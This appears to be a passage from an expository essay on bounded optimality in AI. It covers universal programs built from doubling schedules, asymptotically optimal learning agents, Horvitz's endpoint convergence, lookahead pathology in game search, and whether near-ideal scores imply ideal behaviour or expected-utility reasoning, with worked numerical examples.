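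They build one with a method from *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991). They choose a time $\epsilon$ shorter than the running time of any program that does something. They then find a good program for each of the fixed deadlines $\epsilon$, $2\epsilon$, $4\epsilon$ and so on, doubling each time. The agent runs these programs one after another and uses the best answer so far when it has to act.

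For the three rules, with running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, $\epsilon$ can be 1 second. No rule finishes within 1 second, so the first program is empty. The best rule is $r_1$ for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and $r_3$ for a deadline of 8 seconds. The universal program therefore runs $r_1$, then $r_1$ again, which wastes time, and then $r_3$.

On the original machine, this program does poorly if the deadline is equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds. The answer from $r_3$ arrives after 11 seconds, too late to count, so the program scores 0.16 instead of the best attainable 0.25. On a machine four times faster, $r_1$ finishes after 0.5 seconds and $r_3$ after 2.75. Russell and Subramanian compare this with $r_1, r_2$ on the original machine, which is one of the best programs there and whose rules finish after 2 and 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine never has a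 worse answer than $r_1, r_2$ has on the original, and it scores 0.55. A better program exists for the faster machine, since $r_3$ alone would score 0.58.

A factor of 4 is always enough if each component is exactly optimal for its own deadline. Suppose time runs out after $t$ seconds, and take the first deadline in the doubling series that is at least $t$. It is less than $2t$, because otherwise the previous deadline would have been long enough. The program for that deadline is allowed at least $t$ seconds, so its answer is at least as good as that of any program that must stop at $t$. The earlier programs together take less time than this one is allowed, so the original machine finishes the series up to this point in less than $4t$ seconds, and a machine four times faster finishes it in less than $t$. For example, if time runs out after 5 seconds, the deadline is 8 seconds. The series up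 to that point takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine and 3.75 on the faster one.

If the components are only ABO, each needs its own speedup $k_j$, and the universal program needs four times the largest of them. For example, if each component needs a factor of 3, the universal program needs a factor of 12. The theorem also requires that there be a largest $k_j$, because no constant would cover them all if they kept growing as the deadlines got longer.

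Later research on scheduling has confirmed that 4 is the best possible factor for this kind of construction. The components are *contract algorithms*, which get a time allowance in advance and may return nonsense if anyone stops them early. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, measure a schedule by the largest possible ratio between the time elapsed and the longest run completed so far. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) gives a formula for schedules in which each run is $b$ times as long as the one before. The worst moment comes just before a run ends, when the ratio approaches

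$$\frac{b^2}{b - 1}$$

Doubling makes this 4, while $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$ both give 4.5. Slower growth wastes time on too many short runs, and faster growth makes the agent wait too long for the next answer. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve 4, under very mild assumptions.

Some knowledge of the deadline can lower the ratio. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed in 2023 that a prediction of the interruption time can reduce it to 2 if the prediction is exactly right, and keep it at 4 if the prediction is wrong. But Angelopoulos and colleagues found that an arbitrarily small error can push the ratio back to almost 4. They also study the case where the agent knows a probability distribution for the interruption time, as the mail sorter does. The agent can then always bring the ratio of the average time available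 to the average length of the longest completed run arbitrarily close to $4 \ln 2$, or about 2.77, while keeping the worst-case guarantee of 4.

A universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a herald announces the deadline, the program stops at the announcement. A running taxi meter gives no such signal, and the right moment to stop depends on the cost of time. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program an aspiration level, like that of Simon's house seller. The program stops once its answer reaches the quality that the best program for that utility function has reached when it acts. At a cost of 0.05 per second the level is 0.7, so the universal program continues until $r_3$ has finished. At 0.12 per second the best rule is $r_1$, so the level is 0.2 and the program stops after its first answer. One program can thus serve the whole family of utility functions, but someone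 has to supply a different level for each cost of time.

Russell and Subramanian also ran the universal program in their simulated mail sorter. They used a flatter accuracy curve than before, on which a 5-second network reads 63% of postal codes instead of 99%. At every arrival rate they tried, the universal program on a machine four times faster sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the best program on the original machine. Their theorem already implied that it would do at least as well, so the simulation illustrates the result more than it tests it. Universal programs are useful in practice because they can serve as parts of larger systems. If a designer can divide a known amount of time among the parts, the same doubling method lets the system handle an unknown amount.

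### Harder problems, faster machines and longer experience

Researchers use the word "asymptotic" for other limits as well, and results about one limit don't carry over to another.

| What grows | What stays fixed | What the agent or program has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the environment | The machine, apart from a constant speedup | The best rival program |
| Speed of the machine | The environment | The perfectly rational agent |
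| The agent's experience | The environment and the agent's policy | An agent that knows the environment from the start |

ABO concerns harder environments, while the argument that the best programs approach perfect rationality concerns faster machines. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study longer experience in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They ask whether an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment will eventually act as well as one that knows it completely. Computation takes no time in their model, and some of the agents they consider could not run on any computer.

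At each step the agent acts and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, meaning its complete rule for choosing actions, is a weighted average of its future rewards, in which the weights come from a discount function. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the highest value available in the environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value of the agent's policy $\pi$ from there. A *strongly* asymptotically optimal agent closes the gap in every environment of the class:

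$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \right] = 0$$

A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only needs its average gap over its lifetime to approach zero. It can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for every computable discount function, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments. Their proof starts with an environment that has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each would lose too much reward. A second environment is identical up to that point, but a long enough run of "down" later on unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers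 this reward. Its value stays at ½ or below, while the best policy has a value of at least ¾.

No deterministic agent that a computer could run can achieve the weak version. For any such agent, one can write an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action, so the agent always receives 0. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the world isn't usually so hostile, but note that an environment containing another learner could start an arms race in complexity.

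Agents that no computer can run may do better, depending on how they discount the future. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts on the first one that fits its history, but it also explores at random in bursts that grow longer and rarer. No computer can find the first fitting environment in general. Lattimore and Hutter also give a more far-sighted discount function under which no agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal. At time $t$, an agent with this discount function puts half its weight on rewards after time $2t$. Discovering a hidden reward may then take as long as the agent has already been running, and repeating such experiments for ever would ruin its average.

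The negative result for the strong version covers only deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomizing agent, Inq, that achieves strong optimality with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, as long as the agent doesn't grow ever more far-sighted. Randomness lets an agent keep exploring forever while its probability of exploring falls to zero. For instance, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ still explores infinitely often. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more. However, no one could run Inq as a program, because its initial beliefs depend on the length of the shortest program that computes each environment, which no computer can determine in general.

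Even an agent that meets the strong version may do badly over its life. Both values in the definition are measured from the agent's present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no other agent could do better from there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent explores enough to be asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens to it or eventually becomes impossible for it to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way of earning almost the maximum reward for ever. Perfect rationality depends on the whole history from the first moment, so an agent that does itself lasting damage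 early on and then does as well as it still can may be asymptotically optimal but far from perfectly rational.

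## The argument that the best programs approach perfect rationality

More computing power looks like a promising way to make an agent perfectly rational, although more experience does not reliably do so. The ideal stays the same as machines improve, so if nothing else changes, the best program should approach it. Horvitz (1987) stated an early version of this claim in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*.

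### Horvitz's endpoint convergence

Horvitz wrote about medical software that may have to recommend a treatment before finishing its analysis. He split the *comprehensive value* of a computation into two parts. The first, the *object-related value*, is the expected utility of what the computation reveals about the problem, such as how likely the patient is to have a certain disease. The second is the utility lost by computing, mainly through delay.

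Let $R_c(I, P)$ be the least computation with which an inference method $I$ can solve a problem $P$ completely, and let $R_a$ be the computation that the system actually spends. Horvitz calls their ratio the *resource fraction*:

$$R_f(I, P) = \frac{R_a}{R_c(I, P)}$$

A system that needs 10 minutes for a complete analysis and stops after 4 has a resource fraction of 0.4.

Horvitz then lists properties he wants such systems to have. One is *value continuity*, which means that the value changes smoothly with the resource fraction. Another is *bounded optimality*, which in his usage means that the system picks, from the inference methods available to it, the one with the highest comprehensive value for the problem at hand. Russell and Subramanian later applied the term to whole programs.

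From these two properties Horvitz infers *endpoint convergence*:

$$\lim_{R_f \to 1} V_o(I, P, R_f) = [V_o]$$

Here $V_o$ is the object-related value and $[V_o]$ is its value when a system that follows probability and utility theory has all the computation it needs. He does not spell out the steps, but the main one relies on continuity. When the resource fraction is 1, the analysis is complete, so its value is $[V_o]$. Because the value changes continuously, it must already be close to $[V_o]$ when the fraction is just below 1.

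The resource fraction is defined for a single problem as someone has modeled it. Horvitz concedes that every model leaves something out, and by a complete description he means one that a user or expert considers adequate. At a resource fraction of 1, the system has found the best decision according to its model, which may not be the best decision for the patient. The fraction also falls whenever someone improves the model. If a hospital adds ten diseases and each one doubles the computation needed for a complete analysis, the same computer's resource fraction falls from 1 to about 1/1,000. Such growth is hard to rule out because Gregory Cooper had shown that inference in the type of model Horvitz used is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no method is fast in every case.

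The argument also assumes continuity. An exhaustive chess search that returns nothing until it has finished is worthless after 99% of its computation and finds the right move at 100%. Horvitz admits that continuity is often difficult to achieve on digital computers, and he offers *bounded discontinuity* as a fallback, which requires that a small change in computation change the value by no more than some amount $\epsilon$. Just short of the full computation, the value is then guaranteed only to be within $\epsilon$ of the ideal.

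Harmful delay creates a further difficulty, because bounded optimality maximizes the comprehensive value, while endpoint convergence concerns only the object-related value. In Horvitz's example, a patient in intensive care is struggling to breathe. More computation gives a more precise diagnosis, but the diagnosis loses value as time passes. The comprehensive value therefore rises and then falls, and it can peak before the analysis is complete.

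Horvitz draws these curves without numbers, but a simple case is easy to work out. Suppose that the object-related value rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the 10 minutes that a complete analysis takes, and that a delay of $t$ minutes multiplies it by $1 - t/15$. The comprehensive value is then

$$\frac{t}{10}\left(1 - \frac{t}{15}\right)$$

It peaks at 0.375 after 7.5 minutes, and finishing the analysis would lower it to 0.333. So a bounded-optimal system stops at a resource fraction of 0.75, even if nobody interrupts it.

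On a machine twice as fast, the complete analysis takes 5 minutes, and finishing it is now the best choice, with a value of 0.667. On a machine $k$ times faster, for any $k$ above 4/3, the best comprehensive value is $1 - 2/(3k)$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The resource fraction can rise because the agent waits longer or because its machine is faster, but only a faster machine raises it without the cost of waiting longer. A general argument is therefore more naturally stated in terms of machines than resource fractions.

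### The argument in five premises

Neither Horvitz nor Russell and Subramanian set out the argument in the form reconstructed here. It concerns a series of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, each better than the one before, with the same task environment for all of them.

1. A better machine can do whatever a worse one can, including wait. Every agent function that is feasible on one machine in the series is therefore feasible on the next.
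2. So the best attainable value never falls: $B(M_{j+1}) \ge B(M_j)$.
3. The best attainable value never exceeds the value of the perfectly rational agent function: $B(M_j) \le V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$.
4. Numbers that never fall and never exceed a fixed ceiling approach some limit. So $B(M_j)$ approaches a limit, $B_\infty$.
5. Feasible programs come arbitrarily close to the ideal. For any margin, however small, some machine in the series can run a program that scores within that margin of $V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$.

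If all five hold, $B_\infty$ equals the perfectly rational value, and the shortfall approaches zero.

The first premise mentions waiting because a program acts sooner on a faster machine, which can be a mistake. Suppose a starter's pistol will go off after 3 seconds, and a runner's program takes 5 seconds to trigger the start. On a machine twice as fast, the same program triggers it after 2.5 seconds and the runner is disqualified. The faster machine must therefore be able to idle. In Russell and Subramanian's model, it can imitate a slower machine by executing the same instructions in each time step and doing nothing for the rest of the step. In practice, a new processor may have to translate programs written for the old one, and the first premise then holds only if the new machine has enough extra speed and memory for the translation.

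The second premise follows from the first, because the best score from a larger set of agent functions cannot be lower than the best score from a smaller one. This step holds only if both machines face the same environment. The third premise follows from the definition of perfect rationality. The fourth is a standard theorem about sequences, and it requires the perfectly rational value to be finite.

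None of this shows how high the limit is. For example, a series of increasingly fast machines that can only choose their actions by tossing coins satisfies the first four premises, and its limit is the value of choosing at random.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the fifth premise. Given the first four, it is equivalent to the conclusion, since the best attainable value approaches the ideal exactly when, for every margin, some machine comes within that margin of the ideal. The first four premises ensure that if a program on one machine comes within 1% of the ideal, every later machine in the series can do at least as well.

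### The three rules on faster machines

Russell and Subramanian's rule-running machine shows how the best attainable value can converge to a value other than the ideal. Its three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. When the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the best attainable value on the original machine is 0.25.

A machine $k$ times faster divides every running time by $k$. The rule $r_2$ then finishes after $5/k$ seconds. It beats the deadline with probability $1 - 0.5/k$, so by itself it is worth

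$$0.5\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{k}\right) = 0.5 - \frac{0.25}{k}$$

The same calculation gives $0.7 - 0.49/k$ for $r_3$. The two are equal at $k = 1.2$. No list of several rules beats the better of the two at any speed from $k = 0.7$ upwards, so the best attainable value is

$$B(kM) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.25/k & \text{for } 0.7 \le k \le 1.2 \\ 0.7 - 0.49/k & \text{for } k \ge 1.2 \end{cases}$$

On machines slower than $k = 0.7$, the quick rule $r_1$ does best. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and a perfectly rational agent could always identify it from what it perceives. Such an agent acts at once and scores 1 on any machine.

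| Speedup $k$ | Best program | $r_2$ alone | Shortfall of the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 1.2 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.375 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.602 | 0.450 | 0.398 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.475 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.305 |

The best attainable value rises at every step, and each doubling of speed beyond $k = 1.2$ halves its distance from the limit. But the limit is 0.7, the quality of the best rule available. More speed cannot remove the remaining shortfall of 0.3, because even an infinitely fast machine of this kind could do no better than apply $r_3$ instantly.

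A slower but better rule would raise the limit. Suppose the machine also has a rule $r_4$ with quality 0.95 and a running time of 60 seconds. This rule is useless on the original machine because it cannot finish before the last possible deadline. Once the machine is at least 6.7 times as fast, $r_4$ can finish in time after $r_3$, and the program $r_3, r_4$ becomes the best. At $k = 10$ this program scores 0.73 instead of 0.65, and the new limit is 0.95. To reach a limit of 1, the machine would need either a perfect rule or an endless supply of better and better ones.

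With enough speed, the simulated mail sorter is almost perfect, because its 40-second network misreads about 2 postal codes in 10<sup>16</sup> on the assumed accuracy curve. The three-rule machine and the mail sorter both satisfy the first four premises, but their limits differ because they have different programs to choose from.

For the same reason, the machines in the series generally have to gain memory as well as speed for the fifth premise to be plausible. Russell and Subramanian point out that if a neural network's running time is proportional to its size, the largest network that fits in the machine determines the longest running time. A faster chip with the same memory runs the same networks sooner, but it cannot run a bigger one. Likewise, a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can run only the same finite set of programs, however fast it becomes, so if none of them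 is close to perfect when time is plentiful, more speed will not help.

### Why the same program may not improve

The argument concerns the best program for each machine, which may differ from one machine to the next. In the three-rule example, $r_2$ is one of the best programs on the original machine. If a designer kept $r_2$ on faster and faster machines, performance would approach 0.5, but if the designer switched to $r_3$ at the right moment, it would approach 0.7. The best method also changes in Horvitz's intensive-care example. A fast heuristic method is best when the patient is in crisis, and a slower method, which refines its answer for longer, is best when there is more time. A stored default rule is available almost at once but never improves with more computing time.

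Some programs even get worse with more computation. The best-known cases come from *minimax* search in two-player games. A minimax program looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with an *evaluation function*, a quick estimate of who is winning. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. Programmers had long believed that looking further ahead improves play, and in chess it generally does.

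Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many game trees on which searching deeper does not improve a program's choice of move. On these trees, the probability of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game. Researchers call this effect *lookahead pathology*. Nau assumed that the evaluation function makes independent errors at different positions. A deeper search is then more likely to give every available move the same score, so that the program has to pick one at random.

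A later paper, *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982), found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. Each square of the board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player then does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. A natural evaluation function is the number of 1s still on the board.

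Nau calculated how often a minimax program finds the right move when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. These are some of the results with 15 moves left to play:

| Moves searched ahead | Probability of the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.555 |
| 13 | 0.501 |
| 14 | 1.000 |

A program that looks 13 moves ahead does hardly better than chance, but one that looks 14 moves ahead never makes a mistake, because with one move left the number of 1s shows exactly who can win. Before that point, deeper searches surprisingly choose worse moves, even though this evaluation function becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game and so gives them better estimates.

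A program that always searches as deeply as its machine allows would therefore get worse on faster machines, until it could look 14 moves ahead. This does not contradict the second premise, because the best program need not use all the time it has. On any machine too slow for depth 14, the best fixed-depth program looks one move ahead and stops, with a success rate of 0.588. A plain search to depth 14 evaluates 8,192 times as many positions as a search to depth 1. If speed means positions evaluated per move, the best success rate stays at 0.588 through almost 13 doublings of speed and then jumps to 1. It never falls, but Horvitz's value continuity would require it to rise smoothly.

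Nau suspected that pathology arises because neighbouring positions in Pearl's game have unrelated values. In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. To test this, he kept the rules and the evaluation function but filled the board so that neighbouring positions were similar in strength. In a simulation of 3,200 games, the probability of a correct move with 14 moves left now rose from about 0.88 at depth 1 to 0.98 at depth 12.

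Changing a program's evaluation function can stop deeper search from making its play worse. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognized wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but not when it recognized wins at various levels. This result supports the distinction between the best program and an arbitrary one, since only the program with the second function could take advantage of a faster machine.

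Pathology also occurs in games that people play. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found examples in chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. They concluded that pathology is more common than researchers had thought. It is worst when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions are not very similar, and the evaluation function can return only a few values.

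In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied a newer search method, made famous by the Go program AlphaGo. Monte-Carlo tree search adds one position at a time to its tree. It favours moves with good average results so far, but also explores moves it has tried less often. It then plays the move with the best average. Earlier researchers had proved that the most popular version finds the best move in the limit, although in the worst case the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

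Nguyen and Ramanujan show that the method can get worse before it reaches that limit. They invented a family of games in which a single parameter, the *critical rate*, determines how often a second-best move throws away a win. At the highest rate, every such move does. They prove that at that rate, more search can lead to worse decisions even with a perfect evaluation function, provided that the method's exploration setting is high enough. The proof needs an extreme setting, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions in games where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. But their experiments suggest that more search also leads to worse decisions under a wide range of other conditions. High critical rates are common in real games, too. Using a strong chess engine, they estimated that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9.

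So a proof that a program converges to the right answer doesn't guarantee that it will play better on each faster machine. The guarantee in the second premise applies only if the designer can replace the program, or at least stop it early.

### How far better machines can go

The case for convergence is strongest for finite problems. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the qualifications bounded optimality adds to perfect rationality would make no difference on a powerful enough machine.

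A chess tournament, for example, lasts a limited time, and the computer perceives only moves and clock readings, so it could encounter only finitely many histories. The perfectly rational agent function is then a finite table. A machine with enough memory to store the table, and enough speed to find the right row before the next clock tick, can run a perfectly rational program. The shortfall therefore reaches zero at some machine in the series and stays there. The same reasoning covers any task with finitely many possible histories, if the machines gain enough speed and memory.

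However, speed alone would not make every theoretically correct program perfectly rational. An exhaustive chess search on a machine 10<sup>50</sup> times faster would play on time and never throw away a won position, but it would still ignore its opponents' weaknesses. In a drawn position, it would treat all the moves that keep the draw as equally good, even if one of them set a trap that most grandmasters would fall into.

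The engineer Tshilidzi Marwala defends a more cautious optimism. In *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making* (2013), he argues that technology can shift the limits Simon described. Signal processing can correct some measurement errors, statistical methods can estimate missing data, and artificial intelligence can replace a human brain whose judgement varies with hunger or anger. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory* (2015), he adds the growth in processing power known as Moore's Law, and concludes that Simon's bounds are "in effect flexible".

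Marwala (2018) argues in *The limit of artificial intelligence* that the bounds on machine rationality improve until digital computers reach their physical limits. Quantum computers may then take over until they reach their own limits. He gives three other reasons why a machine can never be fully rational: its information is incomplete, its model of the world is always wrong to some degree, and on most practical problems it cannot know whether it has found the best option.

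These reasons have less force against perfect rationality as Russell and Subramanian define it. Their ideal agent does the best it can with the information it has, so missing information lowers the ideal score as well as the attainable one. An agent may also choose the best action without being able to prove that it is best, or while using a slightly wrong model. The physical limit is a more serious objection, because if the series of machines ends, the best attainable value stops rising at the last machine, whatever limit an endless series would have approached.

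Marwala also claims that rationality is indivisible. In his example, a man with a heart problem who consults both a cardiologist and an astrologer is irrational, not half rational. This is hard to reconcile with Marwala's later conclusion that technology makes machines "more rational". Measuring the shortfall removes the conflict, because an agent either has the perfectly rational agent function or it doesn't, but its score can be closer to the ideal or further from it.

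Such views are common but rarely proved. *Rationality in current era* (Das, 2022) divides recent work into three schools, one of which expects advances in computing and AI to extend the bounds of rationality towards perfect rationality. Das remarks that Marwala argues for more rational machines without giving a rigorous proof.

### What the argument takes for granted

The first four premises are secure if their conditions hold, and the fifth holds for finite problems if the machines gain enough speed and memory. Most of the doubts about the conclusion concern five assumptions:

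- The score is what matters. The argument shows at most that the best programs score nearly as well as a perfectly rational agent, which leaves open whether they behave or reason like one.
- Feasible programs can get arbitrarily close to the ideal. This may fail if no computer, however fast, can compute the ideal.
- The task environment stays the same. If problems become harder or more urgent as machines improve, the best attainable value can fall.
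- Other agents do not improve. A faster chess computer gains much less if its opponents get faster computers too.
- Somebody finds the best program. A machine may be able to run a program that no engineer or training process ever produces.

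## Whether the score, the behaviour or the reasoning converges

If the argument succeeds, the best attainable value rises to the perfectly rational score. People often describe this result by saying that the best programs approach expected-utility maximization. That can mean that the programs' scores approach the ideal score, that their actions become those of the perfectly rational agent, or that they come to contain probabilities and utilities and choose by calculating which action has the highest expected utility. All five premises are about scores, so only the claim about scores follows from them directly.

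### From score to behaviour

A score close to the ideal leaves little room for serious mistakes. This is easiest to see in an episodic environment such as the mail sorter's, where each episode poses a separate problem. Define the agent's loss on a problem as the highest expected utility that any agent could get, given what it perceives, minus the expected utility of what this agent does. Bad luck after a good choice therefore doesn't count as a loss. The loss is never negative, and its average over all episodes is the shortfall per episode, $\varepsilon$. If losses of $r$ or more occur with probability $p$, they add at least $pr$ to that average, so $pr$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Therefore

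$$P(\text{loss} \ge r) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{r}$$

For example, if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the shortfall is 0.001, losses of 0.1 or more occur in at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of episodes. An agent reaches this limit if it loses exactly 0.1 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the rest. If better hardware cuts the shortfall to 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.1%. So the probability of a loss of any fixed size or larger approaches zero as the shortfall does.

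In chess, where moves affect later positions, the loss from a move is how much it lowers the best expected score still attainable. The expected total of these losses over a game equals the shortfall, so the same bound applies to the total loss.

A similar bound appears in work by Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, on agents that may choose at random between two opposite bets. If the better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, the agent gives up a fraction

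$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

of the best possible chance of winning. With odds of 60 to 40, $m$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is $w/3$, so an agent that gives up only 0.001 picks the worse bet 0.3% of the time. As the odds approach 50 to 50, $\delta$ approaches zero whatever the agent does. A high score therefore makes an agent's actions nearly as good as the ideal agent's, but not necessarily the same. If three moves win equally surely, a near-perfect chess program may play any of them.

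### Rare and unfamiliar situations

The bound applies to average performance, so it allows terrible performance in rare situations. A mail sorter with a shortfall of 0.001 could misdirect every letter to a town that receives one letter in 1,000. If such mistakes are disasters, the utility function should penalize them heavily, and the same error rate then produces a much larger shortfall.

Situations that have probability zero under the designer's distribution don't affect the score. Even perfect rationality doesn't require any particular behaviour in them, so two perfectly rational agents for the same task environment may act differently outside it.

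*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The paper constructs two causal models that give the same predictions for everything observable in the original patients. In both, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI guided by either model chooses treatment 1 and gets the ideal score.

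Now suppose the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. According to the first model, treatment 1 now succeeds for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. According to the second model, the figures are 40% and 80%. An AI guided by the second model switches to treatment 0, and if the first model is true, its shortfall jumps from zero to 0.6. Nobody could have predicted this from its perfect record on the original patients. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice after such a change, especially if the new condition was already common, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

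### Equal scores from different programs

Two bounded-optimal programs can behave differently even in the environment for which they are optimal. In the three-rule example, with the deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds, the best attainable value on a machine $k$ times faster is $0.7 - 0.49/k$ for speedups of 1.2 or more. Three programs achieve it: running $r_3$ alone, $r_1$ and then $r_3$, or $r_2$ and then $r_3$. At a speedup of 2, each scores 0.455, but they can have answers of different quality ready at the same deadline.

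| Program | Deadline at 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_3$ | none | none | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $r_1, r_3$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $r_2, r_3$ | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The tie arises because all three rules have the same ratio of quality to running time on the original machine, 0.1 per second. The agent gains as much from having an early answer while $r_3$ runs as it loses from getting the answer from $r_3$ later. If $r_2$ had a quality of 0.6 instead of 0.5, running it first would be strictly better than running $r_3$ alone.

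The three programs' actions converge as the machine gets faster. At a speedup of $k$, all three give the answer from $r_3$ once $12/k$ seconds have passed. The deadline comes earlier than that with probability 60% at a speedup of 2, but only 1.2% at a speedup of 100. Their computations still differ, because one program runs $r_2$ on every problem even though the result almost never matters on a fast machine.

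Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, separate performance from behaviour in a different setting, where an agent with a finite number of internal states learns from experience. They say its behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could reproduce its future actions stops falling. For example, a gambler who settles on one slot machine for ever needs only one state from then on. For performance, they compare pairs of times when the agent is in the same internal state, and measure the largest difference in how well it does from then on. Performance has converged when this difference stops falling.

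In simple problems such as the slot machines, once an agent's behaviour settles, so does its performance. But Abel and colleagues prove that in more general environments either can settle first. They consider an agent that gains experience on fixed hardware, so their result neither supports nor undermines the claim about faster machines. Under their definitions, an agent can also converge on bad behaviour. For example, a gambler who pulls the worst lever for ever has converged in both behaviour and performance.

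### From behaviour to reasoning

Even if two programs behave identically, they may reason differently. One program for noughts and crosses might search through all continuations, assign each a utility and pick the best move. Another might look up the same move in a stored table of a few thousand positions. If both answer within the time allowed for a move, they have the same agent function, so they get the same score in every environment.

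Russell and Subramanian made their definitions neutral about how an agent reasons. They write that what counts about an agent in the first instance is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks", and that an explicit utility function inside the agent is "by no means required".

Better hardware may even make the reasoning of the best programs more varied. In a finite task, a stored table of ideal moves is enough for perfect rationality, though it does no reasoning. No real machine could store such a table for every chess position, so a good chess program today has to calculate. As memory grows, tables become feasible for more tasks, alongside planners that produce the same moves.

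The table still acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, but we learn little from this, because almost anything acts as if it were maximizing something. The economics article *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* proves that any rule of behaviour solves infinitely many decision problems by exact or approximate optimization. A rule is optimal, for instance, under a utility function that gives a point for following it.

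Some theories do predict that an agent becomes a utility maximizer as its capacity grows, but they start with an agent that already responds to utilities. In *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an agent departs from its habits only as far as its capacity to process information allows. If $p_0(a)$ is its habitual probability of taking action $a$ and $v(a)$ is the action's value, it takes the action with probability proportional to

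$$p_0(a)\, e^{\beta v(a)}$$

where $\beta$ grows with capacity. Consider two equally habitual actions worth 1 and 0.9. The agent picks the better one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 10, and 99.995% of the time when $\beta$ is 100. In the limit it always picks the better one. But the values are part of the choice rule from the start, so the model gives no reason to expect that a program without such a rule would acquire one.

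### What a good agent must know

Strong performance on a wide range of goals requires an agent to know a lot about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that anyone who can give such an agent new goals and watch its choices can work out how the environment responds to its actions.

The method uses bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that at most $k$ of its next 10 pushes succeed or that more than $k$ do. A competent robot bets on "more" when $k$ is 6 or lower and on "at most" when $k$ is 7 or higher. The switching point reveals a success rate of about 0.7.

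In general, suppose that the agent can pursue every goal with up to $n$ steps, and that its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ has an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

For the door, goals of up to 1,001 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.1 give an error of at most about 0.02. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and get from any one to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise their actions and to environments they can only partly observe.

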